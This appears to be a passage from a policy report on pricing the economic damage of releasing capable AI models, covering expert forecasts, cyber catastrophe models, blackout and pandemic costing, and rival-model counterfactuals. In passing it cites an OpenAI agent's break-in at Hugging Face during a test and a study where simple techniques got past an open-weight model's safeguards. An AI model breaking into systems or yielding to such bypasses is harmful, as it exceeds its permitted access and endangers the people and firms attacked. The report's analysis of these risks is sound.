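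Asking the same people repeatedly would show how much their answers depend on the latest model. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts who make forecasts about AI every month. In 2026 the panel returned to a first-round question about AI's effect on society by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Its members still disagree a great deal. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median forecasts for a hard programming test were low, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030. The institute plans to identify the most accurate members and see what else they believe, which is close to the idea behind Cooke's method.

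Repeating a survey may also become much cheaper if AI systems can stand in for human forecasters. By July 2026, the best AI systems were about as accurate as superforecasters on a standard set of questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Researchers can check the answers to those questions within months. Computer worms that cause $10 billion in damage, however, are so rare that neither people nor AI systems have a track record of predicting them.

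## Insurers' catastrophe models

Every year, insurers that sell cyber cover have to estimate the cost of rare, widespread attacks, because a single attack could bring claims from thousands of customers. The modelling company RMS (2020) contrasts this with earthquakes. An insurer can cover buildings in both Japan and California without worrying that one earthquake will damage both, but companies in the two places may well run the same software, so one cyberattack could hit both.

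Insurers estimate such losses with catastrophe models, simulations like those they use for hurricanes and earthquakes. These models count all the victims of one event together, which the standard simulation based on incident records does badly. They can also turn a change in attack rates into a full distribution of yearly losses.

### From an attack to an insurance claim

A cyber catastrophe model has four parts:

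1. The event catalogue lists simulated events, such as ransomware spreading through a popular program, and gives each one a yearly rate.
2. The dependency map records which companies use which technology, and so which ones each event could reach.
3. Damage functions convert the severity of an event into a loss for each company, using details such as its revenue and the quality of its backups.
4. Policy terms determine how much of that loss the insurer pays.

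Modellers pay most attention to single points of failure, the technologies that many companies depend on. According to *AI Catastrophe Risk* by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, the company CyberCube describes each event in its catalogue by its attacker, method, single point of failure and impact.

Policy terms can greatly change how much an insurer pays. Suppose an outage costs a company $100,000 an hour, and its policy covers lost income after an eight-hour waiting period, up to a limit of $1 million. If the outage lasts six hours, the company loses $600,000 and the insurer pays nothing, because the waiting period hasn't ended. If it lasts 24 hours, the company loses $2.4 million, of which $1.6 million falls after the waiting period, but the insurer pays only the $1 million limit. The model repeats this calculation for every policyholder the event affects and adds up the payments.

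### Average annual loss and the exceedance curve

Here is a catalogue of five events, with invented numbers:

| Event | Rate per year | Insured loss | Rate × loss | Chance per year of an event at least this costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty update from a software supplier | 0.2 | $1 billion | $200 million | 29.9% (1 in 3) |
| Data theft through file-transfer software | 0.1 | $2 billion | $200 million | 14.4% (1 in 7) |
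| Ransomware through a shared IT provider | 0.04 | $8 billion | $320 million | 5.4% (1 in 19) |
| Accidental cloud outage | 0.01 | $20 billion | $200 million | 1.5% (1 in 67) |
| Destructive worm | 0.005 | $40 billion | $200 million | 0.5% (1 in 200) |

The fourth column adds up to $1.12 billion, which is the average annual loss. This is not the loss in a typical year, because in about 70% of years none of the five events happens. The worm accounts for 18% of the average even though it happens only once in 200 years. Verisk, another modelling company, similarly warns that its average for natural catastrophes is not meant to predict the loss in any particular year.

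The last column comes from adding up rates. Events that cost at least $8 billion have a combined rate of 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.055 a year. If events happen independently, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−0.055), or 5.4%. Plotting these chances against the losses gives the exceedance probability curve. Insurers usually use the curve to look up the loss for a given probability, such as 0.5% for the one-in-200-year loss.

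This curve shows the loss from the largest single event of the year. Insurers also use curves for the year's total loss, which can include several events. In 2019, CyberCube and Guy Carpenter, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers, estimated the one-in-100-year total for the American market at $14.6 billion.

Real models need far more than five events. Moody's argues that covering cyber risk with fixed scenarios would require billions of them, because every piece of software creates its own risk.

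### Three models and one set of policies

CyberCube, Guidewire and Moody's, which took over RMS, sell the three longest-established cyber models. Guidewire's model, Cyence, is named after the company that produced the WannaCry estimates Halstead and Righetti could not trace. Verisk offers a platform where insurers can run models from several independent vendors side by side.

Guy Carpenter's *Behind the Firewall* (2025) compares the three established models on the same policies, scaled up to represent the whole cyber insurance market of 2024. The broker first adjusted the models' settings to make the results comparable.

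| Model | One-in-50-year loss | One-in-200-year loss |
|---|---|---|
| CyberCube | $24.9 billion | $45.6 billion |
| Guidewire Cyence | $9.3 billion | $24.1 billion |
| Moody's | $6.7 billion | $20.1 billion |

The models' highest estimate of the one-in-50-year loss is 3.7 times the lowest, and for the one-in-200-year loss the ratio is 2.3. A loss of about $24 billion happens roughly once in 50 years in CyberCube's model and once in 200 years in Guidewire's.

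The models also differ on what makes up the losses. Victims' own lost business accounts for between 13% and 46% of the one-in-200-year loss, depending on the model. CyberCube expects the worst cloud outages to cost about as much as the worst ransomware outbreaks, while Moody's gives cloud outages the lowest losses of the three.

Some of the disagreement comes from data about the firms rather than assumptions about attackers. RMS (2019) describes an earlier comparison in which several modelling companies estimated losses for 46 American firms. Excluding one extreme outlier, their results differed by a factor of 4.1 for the one-in-100-year loss and 6.7 for the one-in-10,000-year loss. For one firm, one estimate of annual revenue was at least ten times another.

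Data on the technology policyholders use are even scarcer. Guy Carpenter's *Refocusing the Lens* (2024) used a sample of 50,000 policyholders, and fewer than 10% had such data. Coalition, an insurer that promotes its own model, argues that using revenue or location instead can distort or inflate the simulated losses.

No catastrophe has been large enough to show which model is most accurate. In the updates that *Refocusing the Lens* examined, Guidewire removed some of its most severe events because it doubted they were plausible, while CyberCube increased the number of companies that its largest events would hit. Guy Carpenter says the models rely heavily on expert judgement and "remain untested" against large catastrophes. The tails of these models are therefore partly another form of expert elicitation, but less is published about who gave the answers and why. As an assistant secretary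 of the US Treasury, Steele said cyber models were improving but still depended heavily on their assumptions, particularly in the tail.

Because vendors sell these models, outsiders can check few of the assumptions. One exception is a model that three insurance-industry companies published to make the method transparent, according to Araullo's *Beazley, Munich Re, Gallagher Re unveil cyber risk model for malware events*. The model covers only three malware scenarios.

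### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed more than eight million Windows computers. It was an accident, but it affected many companies at once, which is the kind of event catastrophe models are meant to simulate. The estimates in the table come from Carrier Management (2024), Guy Carpenter's *A Closer Look* (2024), CyberCube, Insurance Journal (2024) and the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*. The estimate by Parametrix, an insurer, includes only the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, excluding Microsoft.

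| Estimate by | Losses included | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Verisk's claims unit | Insured | At least $250 million |
| Guy Carpenter | Insured | $300 million–$1 billion |
| CyberCube | Insured | $400 million–$1.5 billion |
| Parametrix | Insured, Fortune 500 | $540 million–$1.08 billion |
| Guidewire Cyence | Total | $1–3 billion |
| Parametrix | Total direct losses, Fortune 500 | $5.4 billion |

The estimates of insured losses overlap, but the total losses are much less certain. Parametrix's total for fewer than 500 companies is higher than Guidewire's total for everyone. Parametrix estimated that insurance covered only 10–20% of the loss.

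Waiting periods explain much of the gap. Guy Carpenter reports that policies typically cover lost business only after an outage has lasted 4 to 12 hours, and its *Behind the Firewall* says companies restored 90% of systems within 12 hours. Some policies may also not have covered outages that weren't caused by an attack. A year later, industry sources called the financial impact negligible, according to Insurance Insider US's *The legacy of CrowdStrike’s outage, one year on*. Their assessment suggests that the insured loss was near the low end.

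These estimates are a weak test of the models, because analysts made them after the outage. Some vendors' catalogues contained only malicious events. Guy Carpenter took the closest simulated events and changed the affected software, the number of victims and the length of the outage. It counted only lost business, not costs such as ransoms and data recovery. That is a reasonable way to estimate a loss quickly, but it doesn't show that the models had given such an outage the right probability.

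CyberCube's figures allow a rough check of the probability. The company estimated that a loss of this size should happen once every two to six years, or three to ten times in 20 years. But it also said the outage could be the largest insured cyber loss of the past 20 years. Both can be true if the market used to be much smaller, since the same outage would then have cost insurers less. A fairer test would apply today's policies to every outage and attack of the past 20 years.

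Even a good result on that test would be little evidence that the models estimate rare, extreme losses well, because the outage was much smaller than those. CyberCube estimated the loss from the outage at 3–10% of the industry's yearly premiums, and the one-in-200-year loss at 234%.

### Losses that insurance does not cover

A release estimate should include total losses, but an insurer's curve covers only insured losses, so an analyst who starts from one has to scale it up. If insurance covered 10–20% of the losses from every catastrophe, as Parametrix estimated for CrowdStrike, the one-in-200-year insured losses of $20–46 billion would imply total losses of about $100 billion to $460 billion. The higher figure is three times the loss from the costliest worm in Halstead and Righetti's range.

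The insured share of losses from the CrowdStrike outage probably does not apply to a major attack. A long outage would outlast the policies' waiting periods, and an attack would also trigger cover for investigations, data recovery and ransoms, which would raise the insured share. But many companies would reach their policy limits and bear all further losses themselves, which would lower it.

Insured losses also leave out whatever policies exclude. Cyber policies commonly exclude war, and Steele said uncertainty about the models had led insurers to tighten wording and broaden exclusions. Russian military intelligence launched NotPetya, and the experts' answers in GovAI's survey pointed to leading states as the most likely source of the next major worm. An insured-loss curve that leaves out such attacks would omit much of the danger those experts had in mind.

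The curves also give little information about places where few people buy cyber insurance. *Behind the Firewall* cites an estimate that only 4–7% of the potential market in Asia has it. The United States accounts for about 70% of the cyber insurance market, according to Howden Re's *Cygenesis* (2026). Insurers therefore have the least data on some of the firms outside the United States that Surnow expects to suffer most.

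### Adding a model release

As with the simulation from incident records, an analyst would run a catastrophe model once without the release and once with it. Guy Carpenter (2025) and Guidewire did something similar when they examined how cuts to American cyber agencies might affect insurers' losses.

A release could increase the rate of attacks, the number of companies each attack hits, or both. The table below applies these changes to the data theft, ransomware and worm in the earlier example. The faulty update and the cloud outage are accidents, so they stay the same.

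| Run | Average annual loss | Chance of an event costing $40 billion or more | Chance of one costing $50 billion or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | $1.12 billion | 0.50% | 0% |
| Attacks 50% more frequent | $1.48 billion | 0.75% | 0% |
| 50% more victims per attack | $1.48 billion | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| Both changes | $2.02 billion | 0.75% | 0.75% |

More frequent attacks and larger attacks each add $360 million to the average annual loss. Only larger attacks make a $50 billion event possible.

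Faster spread mostly increases the number of victims, because defenders have less time to disconnect their systems. It can also lengthen outages if too many companies need repairs at once. Longer outages can increase insured losses much faster than total losses. Under the policy described earlier, an outage that lasted 12 hours instead of six would double the company's loss to $1.2 million and raise the insurer's payment from nothing to $400,000.

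AI can help attackers reach more victims without giving them better exploits. Laux and colleagues describe an attacker who used AI in early 2026 to break into more than 600 Fortinet firewalls in at least 55 countries. The attacker relied on weak passwords and exploited no flaws in the firewalls. A second run that changed only the rate of exploit-based attacks would miss campaigns like this one.

Current models may omit relevant events. The Cyber Industry Steering Group's *Multi-client targeted attacks*, a paper by Moody's and three insurance companies, describes campaigns against many chosen companies as the "missing link" of cyber catastrophe models. Such campaigns take a lot of skilled work, which a capable AI model might make cheap.

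A catastrophe model can calculate the financial effect of each change, but the size of the change has to come from another method, such as a survey of opinion. Respondents to GovAI's survey thought that AI able to write elite exploits would roughly triple the chance of a $10 billion worm. Tripling the worm's rate in the example adds $400 million to the average annual loss and raises the chance of a $40 billion event from 0.5% to 1.5%.

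A release would also make it less safe to assume that events are independent. Many groups would gain the same ability at once, so several attacks could happen in the months before defenders caught up. *A Closer Look* counts five mid-sized cyber events in little more than a year, including CrowdStrike, and says that together they could cost insurers more than 10% of a year's premiums. A release might increase the number of years with several such events more than it increases the chance of one enormous attack.

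### CyberCube's six families

CyberCube published a framework for AI losses on 1 September 2026, according to CyberCube (2026). It sorts them into six families of events, but gives neither rates nor loss estimates. The examples are the framework's own:

| Family | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Media, regulatory and protected information | The way a developer built or trained the AI breaks the law | Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors |
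| Output generation failure | The AI gives a person bad information | Deloitte's partial refund for a report with invented citations |
| Automated decision failure | The AI takes a harmful action | An OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face during a test |
| AI physical perils | An AI's decision injures people or damages property | A $243 million verdict against Tesla |
| Adversarial exploitation | Attackers use AI or manipulate it | A deepfake video call that cost the engineering firm Arup $25.6 million |
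| Supply chain and dependency failure | An AI service fails, or somebody withdraws it | The temporary withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 |

Most of these families concern companies' own use of AI. For a release estimate that counts only misuse, the main family is adversarial exploitation, which includes automated attacks and AI-enabled worms. Physical perils also matter, because CyberCube includes the deliberate use of AI to cause physical harm, for example with biological agents.

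The framework also has a grid that matches the six families with eleven types of insurance policy, such as cyber, property and product liability. Insurers are supposed to mark each of the 66 squares as covered, excluded or unclear. CyberCube left them all blank because the answers depend on each insurer's wording. Hinton (2026), in *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map*, calls the blank grid the report's most useful page. For a modeller, the blanks mean that the policy terms are unknown for many AI losses, so even a perfect simulation of the event would not show what insurers would pay.

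The dependency map has a similar problem. Laux and colleagues point out that an outside scan can show that a company uses Claude but cannot easily show what for. A company that uses it to draft emails could manage without it for a week, while one that uses it to process payments might lose money within hours.

Others in the industry doubt that AI has changed much. Jim Williamson, chief executive of the insurer Everest, told a conference in June that insurers were in "the same arms race we were before AI" (Sclafane, 2026, *Mythos Myths*). He may be right about the present balance between attackers and defenders, but his remark includes no estimate to put into a model.

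Insurers might reduce their cover if they became more worried. Howden Re reports that ten companies provide about 87% of cyber reinsurance, the insurance that insurers buy for themselves, and expects that even a moderate catastrophe could make the market react sharply. If a few large reinsurers withdrew after a release, victims would bear more of the later losses themselves, so insured losses could fall while total losses rose.

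### Requiring insurers to estimate AI disasters

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose that the US government collect loss estimates for severe AI scenarios, as it does for terrorism. They base the proposal on the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which Congress created after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to share extreme losses between insurers and the government.

Each year, the US Treasury writes a detailed attack scenario for the programme. Insurers estimate the total loss and how much of it they, other insurers and the government would pay. An outside organisation combines the answers and removes the names before the Treasury receives them. Participation has been mandatory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers, and at least 90% respond.

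In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider with malware. The Treasury tells insurers to assume that the provider restores service within a week. Modelled losses from another scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, exceeded $240 billion. The programme costs the government $4–7 million a year to run.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that AI disasters may be less predictable than terrorism and could set off further disasters. But they argue that insurers already know how to estimate many of the consequences, because a cloud outage or an epidemic does similar damage whether or not AI helped cause it. They add that terrorism also looked uninsurable in 2001. This is a good answer to doubts that insurers could estimate the losses at all.

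A more serious objection is that the exercise assumes the attack happens. It estimates the cost of a disaster but not its probability, and a release decision depends on how much the release changes that probability. The government also partly determined the severity, because much of the loss in the 2026 scenario depends on how long the cloud provider is offline, which the Treasury set at one week. Insurers know how to estimate the claims from a week-long outage, but they have no special knowledge of whether a new AI model would make the outage more likely or extend it to a month.

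Carpenter and colleagues also expect underwriting to discourage exaggeration because insurers are used to having money at stake. But an insurer that answers a survey about a hypothetical disaster does not have to sell cover at the price its answer implies. More than 700 insurers may have responded in 2017, but if most use the same few catastrophe models, their answers will share the same errors.

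The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington research institute, told the Treasury that the terrorism programme does not suit cyber risk, partly because most cyber incidents would not count as terrorism. That is mainly an argument against using the programme to pay for cyber losses, and the government could copy the programme's survey without insuring those losses. But insurers would still need to know which losses to count, and the blank squares in CyberCube's grid suggest that many insurers do not.

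An AI version could avoid some of these problems by asking insurers to estimate the losses from each scenario at several levels of severity, such as the cloud provider being offline for a day, a week or a month. Security specialists could then estimate the probability of each level with and without the release. Multiplying each loss by the change in its probability and adding the results would give the marginal damage from that scenario. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends a federal database of AI incidents. Observed rates from that database could eventually replace some of the specialists' guesses about common events, but estimates for the rarest events would still depend on guesses.

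## Costing extreme events that have never happened

Scenario costing works out in detail what one imagined disaster would cost and leaves its probability until last. Analysts use it when nothing similar has ever happened, as with a cyberattack that cuts off power to a third of the United States. It has four steps:

1. Specify the event, including where it happens and whom it affects.
2. Count what stops working, and for how long.
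3. Convert the stoppage into money, usually as lost output.
4. Estimate how likely the event is, with and without the release.

Only the last step involves the AI model.

### The cost of electricity that never arrives

Analysts usually estimate the cost of a blackout using the value of lost load, the cost to customers of each unit of electricity they wanted but did not get. This value is much higher than the price of electricity, because a shop that loses a few cents' worth of power can lose many dollars in sales.

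Researchers often measure it by survey. The consultancy Brattle, in its *Value of Lost Load Study Final Report* (2024), asked Texan households what they would pay to avoid an outage and Texan businesses what one would cost them. The results are in dollars per megawatt-hour (1,000 kilowatt-hours):

| Customers | 1-hour outage | 8-hour outage | 16-hour outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households | $3,964 | $1,407 | $1,091 |
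| Small businesses | $666,907 | $195,591 | $239,280 |
| Larger businesses | $22,721 | $6,507 | $9,463 |
| Whole grid | $35,685 | $10,435 | $13,581 |

The figure for small businesses is high because they use little electricity, so even a moderate loss is large per unit of it. Values mostly fall as an outage gets longer, but for businesses they rose again between 8 and 16 hours.

The London insurance market Lloyd’s, in *Business Blackout* (2015), applied the method to an imagined cyberattack that leaves 93 million people in 15 states and Washington DC without power. In the mildest of three versions, it takes two weeks to reconnect 90% of the area. Adding up the share of the area without power on each day gives 3.78 days, so customers lose as much electricity as if the whole area had gone dark for just under four days. The area uses 951 billion kilowatt-hours a year:

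951 billion × 3.78 ÷ 365 = 9.85 billion kilowatt-hours not supplied

9.85 billion × $6.18 = $60.9 billion

The $6.18 is an average over 16 sectors. Households lose $2.21 per kilowatt-hour, while shops and wholesalers lose $37.08. Shops and wholesalers use 4% of the electricity but account for 24% of the loss.

According to Lloyd's technical appendix, these values come from an Austrian study that surveyed 267 business locations. They cover outages of up to 48 hours, and Lloyd's applied the 48-hour values to outages lasting weeks. Using the Texan 16-hour average instead would raise the total to $134 billion, ignoring inflation between the two studies. Small firms account for most of the difference. If every business had the value that Brattle found for larger ones, the total would be about $64 billion.

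### Losses outside the blackout

A factory that still has power can lose money when a blackout hits its suppliers or customers. Input-output models trace these losses using tables of what each industry buys from the others. *Quantifying the daily economic impact of extreme space weather* (Oughton, Skelton and colleagues, 2017) describes upstream losses, where firms lose orders from customers in the blackout, and downstream losses, where firms run out of parts and services they buy from the blackout area.

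In this upstream example with invented numbers, every firm spends half its revenue on inputs from other firms and keeps the rest as wages and profit, the part that counts towards GDP. A blackout stops $10 billion of sales to consumers. The firms without power lose $5 billion in wages and profit, their suppliers lose $2.5 billion, the suppliers' own suppliers lose $1.25 billion, and so on. The losses add up to $10 billion, half of it outside the firms that lost power.

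Oughton and colleagues found almost the same split when they modelled American blackouts caused by solar storms. Direct losses averaged 49% of the total, which ranged from $6.2 billion to $42 billion a day depending on the area affected. In *A physics-engineering-economic model coupling approach for estimating the socioeconomic impacts* (2024), Oughton, Bor and colleagues later added a model of the grid itself and estimated losses of $6 billion to just over $10 billion a day.

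Input-output models assume that firms cannot switch suppliers or change how they work. That may be roughly right for a few days, but over several months it overstates the loss. Firms can also catch up on delayed orders, as Beiersdorf did after NotPetya. General equilibrium models let prices and purchases adjust, but they need more assumptions about how people respond.

Lloyd's used a macroeconomic model to estimate that the mildest of its blackout scenarios would cost the United States $243 billion in GDP over five years, four times the direct loss. It assumed that consumption and labour productivity would halve in places without power, that exports from those places would stop, and that confidence would fall by 5%. Averaged over the whole country for three months, the halving is a drop of 0.61%. If GDP fell by that much for one quarter and then recovered, the loss would be only about $27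 billion. Most of the $243 billion must therefore come from exports, the slow recovery and the assumed fall in confidence.

### What a $100 billion blackout would take

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (Matthew van der Merwe, GovAI, July 2026) works back from a cost to the event that would cause it. It estimates that $100 billion in damage would require a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 700 million person-days without power, at about $143 per person-day.

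Other studies imply a higher cost per person and so a shorter blackout. The row for solar storms uses the most extreme case, in which 66% of Americans lose power at a cost of $41.5 billion a day, according to AGU's *Extreme space weather-induced electricity blackouts could cost U.S. more than $40 billion*.

| Basis | Loss per person per day | Days for 100 million people to lose $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
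| GovAI | $143 | 7 |
| Lloyd’s, direct losses | $173 | 5.8 |
| Oughton and colleagues, solar storm | about $200 | 5 |
| Lloyd’s, five-year GDP loss | $691 | 1.4 |

All of these blackouts are far larger than any that hackers have caused. GovAI estimates that a week-long blackout of 100 million people would be roughly 10,000 times more disruptive than any recorded cyberattack on a grid. The worst recorded attack therefore left people without power for about 70,000 person-days. Even the 1.4-day blackout in the last row would be about 2,000 times as large.

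Attackers can get into dozens of energy sites without destabilizing a national grid. In 2025, they got into about 30 Polish energy facilities. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report 2025* found that the attack did not affect the grid's stability, and that losing the output of all of them would not have done so either.

GovAI examined two routes to a $100 billion blackout and concluded that the main constraint on attackers is operational capacity rather than any single technical skill. To black out a third of the country for a week, attackers would need to combine many kinds of expertise and coordinate attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. A computer worm, by contrast, can spread to millions of machines using one elite exploit.

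Coordination is hard because the chances of failure at each target compound. A hypothetical operation that must succeed at all of 50 targets, with an independent 90% chance at each, has only a 0.5% chance of success. Raising the chance at each target to 99% raises the overall chance to 61%. Real attackers could probably succeed despite some failures, but the example suggests that a model that made every part of an operation more reliable would add more risk than one that solved a single hard problem. Benchmarks for writing exploits are therefore weak evidence about this scenario. The AI Security Institute's simulated intrusion is more relevant, though it covered only one company's network.

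The effect of AI also depends on who the attackers are. GovAI thinks the most capable states may already be able to cause such a blackout. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, also doubts that existing security would stop a determined and capable adversary. But outside a war, fear of retaliation seems to deter these states, so better tools might not make an attack much more likely. Less skilled groups would need far more help, and GovAI expects that any AI able to provide it would pose more serious risks in other areas.

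For these reasons, GovAI considers the $100 billion blackout a poor trigger for costly safeguards that address only that scenario. It suggests that attacks causing $10 billion in damage, which look qualitatively easier to carry out, may be more useful thresholds. At the same cost per person, $10 billion in damage would mean 10 million people losing power for a week, or 100 million losing it for about 17 hours.

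### A blackout and a payments failure

Lloyd's (2023) also estimates that a cyberattack on a major payments system would cost the world economy between $2.2 trillion and $16 trillion over five years, with a weighted average of $3.5 trillion. In Lloyd's *Counting the economic cost*, the economy takes a severe shock in the first year and recovers fully by the third. GDP also recovers within three years in the blackout scenario.

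| Scenario | Version | Five-year GDP loss | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| US blackout | 2 weeks to restore 90% | $243 billion | "Within" 1 in 200 years, for the scenario as a whole |
| | 3 weeks to restore 90% | $544 billion | |
| | 4 weeks to restore 90% | $1.02 trillion | |
| Payments failure | Major | $2.2 trillion | 3.32% |
| | Severe | about $9 trillion | 0.50% |
| | Extreme | $16 trillion | 0.12% |

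The average and the other two losses imply the $9 trillion figure. The blackout figures cover only American losses, while the payments figures cover the world. The United States accounts for $1.1 trillion of the average payments loss, about as much as it would lose in the longest blackout.

The probability estimates are much less reliable than the loss estimates. Lloyd's (2015) places the blackout in a class of events "well within" the one-in-200-year benchmark that insurers must be able to survive, which seems to mean a chance of at least 0.5% a year. The technical appendix contains frequency curves for past American outages, but some of the data behind them cannot be right. They include a thunderstorm that supposedly cut off 330 gigawatts in one region, although Lloyd's estimates peak demand in that region and its neighbour together at 190 gigawatts. Even accurate storm records would be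 of little use in estimating how often somebody will attack a grid. *Lights Out* (Johansmeyer, 2025), which compares cyberattacks with hurricanes, suggests that the fear of such an attack may be more real than the risk.

Lloyd's gives the major version of the payments failure a 3.32% chance of happening in the next five years, but also calls it a one-in-30-year event, which would have about a 16% chance of happening in that time. Whether the probabilities are annual or five-year matters because Lloyd's multiplies loss by probability to get an expected loss of $140 billion. That is $28 billion a year if the probabilities cover five years, but $140 billion a year if they are annual.

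Lloyd's also observes that most payments companies write their own software and may have few dependencies in common, which is hard to reconcile with either reading. An attack would have to be extremely sophisticated to spread through the whole system. Lloyd's acknowledges that the cost and frequency of such an attack are difficult to model.

### When deaths make up most of the cost

In a pandemic, lost output may be the smaller part of the harm. In its survey on biological weapons, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached several hypothetical levels of ability.

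Lloyd’s (2024) estimates that a pandemic would cost the world $13.6 trillion in GDP over five years. Multiplying that by the increase in risk gives

(1.5% − 0.3%) × $13.6 trillion = $163 billion a year

This total excludes the value of the lives lost. Deaths can be converted to dollars using the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay to avoid small risks of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $83 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $8.3 million to prevent one expected death.

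Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, uses roughly this value, equating 12,000 expected deaths with about $100 billion. The same study gives a range of 100,000 to 10 million deaths for an epidemic that a lone attacker starts, with a central figure of 2.5 million. The table multiplies several possible costs by the same 1.2 percentage points:

| What the estimate counts | Cost of the epidemic | Added expected loss per year |
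|---|---|---|
| GDP, mildest Lloyd's version | $7.3 trillion | $88 billion |
| GDP, Lloyd's average | $13.6 trillion | $163 billion |
| GDP, worst Lloyd's version | $41.7 trillion | $500 billion |
| 100,000 deaths | $0.8 trillion | $10 billion |
| 2.5 million deaths | $21 trillion | $250 billion |
| 10 million deaths | $83 trillion | $1 trillion |

The results differ by a factor of 100, although every row uses the same probabilities. The survey's threshold of 100,000 deaths also fits poorly with the GDP figures, because an epidemic could kill that many people without shutting down world trade. Multiplying the experts' probability by the cost of a global pandemic therefore probably overstates the lost output.

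The last three rows are proportional to the value placed on a life. At $4 million per life, 2.5 million deaths would cost $10 trillion, less than the average GDP loss. Analysts also have to decide whether to use the same value everywhere. People in poor countries can pay less to avoid risk, so using local values would make a death in Malawi count for much less than one in Denmark. Many people would reject that on moral grounds, which is another reason to count deaths separately.

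Adding the cost of deaths to the GDP loss can also mislead. Lloyd's expects lockdowns and travel restrictions to cause much of the economic damage, and governments impose these to save lives. The pandemic that does the most economic damage may therefore not be the one that kills the most people.

Righetti's estimate of the effect of AI is a median, and the uncertainty is so skewed that the average is much higher. If AI systems passed two capability thresholds and nobody took further precautions, the estimated yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000, with a 90% range from 1,200 to 305,000. Eleven reviewers gave a lower median of 8,000 deaths. A lognormal curve with Righetti's median and a range that wide has an average of nearly 58,000 deaths. The same method gives an average of 8,000 for the baseline,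 so the average rises by about 50,000 deaths. That is more than $400 billion a year, compared with $100 billion when calculated from Righetti's medians.

Better evidence about AI can narrow the disagreement over probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* followed a randomised trial of whether access to language models improved people's laboratory skills. After respondents saw the results and each other's forecasts, their estimates of the risk moved closer together, and most fell slightly. Respondents also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement, the risk of an outbreak would only double. Doubling a baseline of 0.3% would add $41 billion a year at Lloyd's average GDP loss, a quarter of the $163 billion above.

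### Limits on cost, guesses about probability

The size of the economy limits what a blackout can cost while it lasts. The area in the Lloyd's scenario produces 32% of American output. In 2015 that share was worth about $16 billion a day, or $60 billion over 3.78 days. The direct loss of $61 billion is about the same, even though Lloyd's expects some businesses to keep working with generators. The Texan values gave $134 billion, more than twice what the area would have produced. Spoiled food and damaged machines can push losses above lost output, but a gap that large suggests that values for a 16-hour outage are too high for one that lasts weeks.

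Losses after the power returns are harder to bound, because they depend on how long investors and customers stay away. For a pandemic, the bounds are so wide that severity is about as uncertain as probability. Righetti's range for deaths spans a factor of 100, and the range for the yearly chance of an epidemic with AI assistance, 0.15% to 13%, spans a factor of about 85.

Physical and economic limits don't help much to estimate the probability. If a release raised the yearly chance of the mildest blackout from 0.5% to 0.6%, the marginal damage would be $243 million a year. The average gap between such blackouts would shrink from 200 years to 167, a change nobody could detect from experience.

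An analyst can instead ask how much a release would have to raise the yearly probability of each event to add $10 billion a year in expected losses:

| Event | Cost | Increase needed, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| US blackout, mildest version | $243 billion | 4.1 |
| Payments failure, average | $3.5 trillion | 0.29 |
| Pandemic, average GDP loss | $13.6 trillion | 0.07 |
| Pandemic with 2.5 million deaths | $21 trillion | 0.05 |

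For the blackout, that would mean going from one every 200 years to about one every 22, and it is hard to believe a single release could cause such an increase. For the pandemic, the GDP loss alone would still be $10 billion a year even if the experts' estimate of a 1.2 percentage point increase were 16 times too high.

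## What would have happened without the release

Most estimates so far compare a release with a world in which attackers never get a similar model. Halstead and Righetti, for example, asked survey respondents to assume a baseline in which AI stopped improving. Such comparisons come closer to measuring gross harm, which is all the damage people do with the model, than marginal damage. Some of the gross harm would have happened anyway, because another developer would have published a model just as good. Defenders can also use the model to prevent attacks, and many people who could use it for crime never will.

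### When an equivalent model is on its way

Suppose attackers use a newly published model to cause $1 billion of damage a month, or $12 billion in a year. If a rival would have published an equivalent model after six months anyway, the same attacks would have started then. The release adds only the first six months of damage, or $6 billion.

Attacks may not come at a steady rate, so the last column of the table divides the same $12 billion into $2 billion a month for the first three months, $1 billion a month for the next three, and $0.5 billion a month for the rest of the year.

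| Equivalent model arrives after | Marginal damage, steady attacks | Marginal damage, early surge |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $3 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 6 months | $6 billion | $3 billion |
| 12 months | $12 billion | $12 billion |

If damage surges soon after a model comes out and a rival model arrives six months later, damage would still surge in the second half of the year without the release, costing $9 billion. The release brings that surge forward and adds $3 billion to the year's total. An analyst who counted only the first three months would report $6 billion.

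Nobody knows the arrival date in advance, so the analyst should average over the possible dates. If the three dates in the table are equally likely, the expected marginal damage from steady attacks is $7 billion.

The rival model also has to be as useful to attackers as the released one, and a well-guarded commercial service is not. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers, compares guarded Claude models with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. It reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against the Claude models, though Anthropic has a commercial interest in that result.

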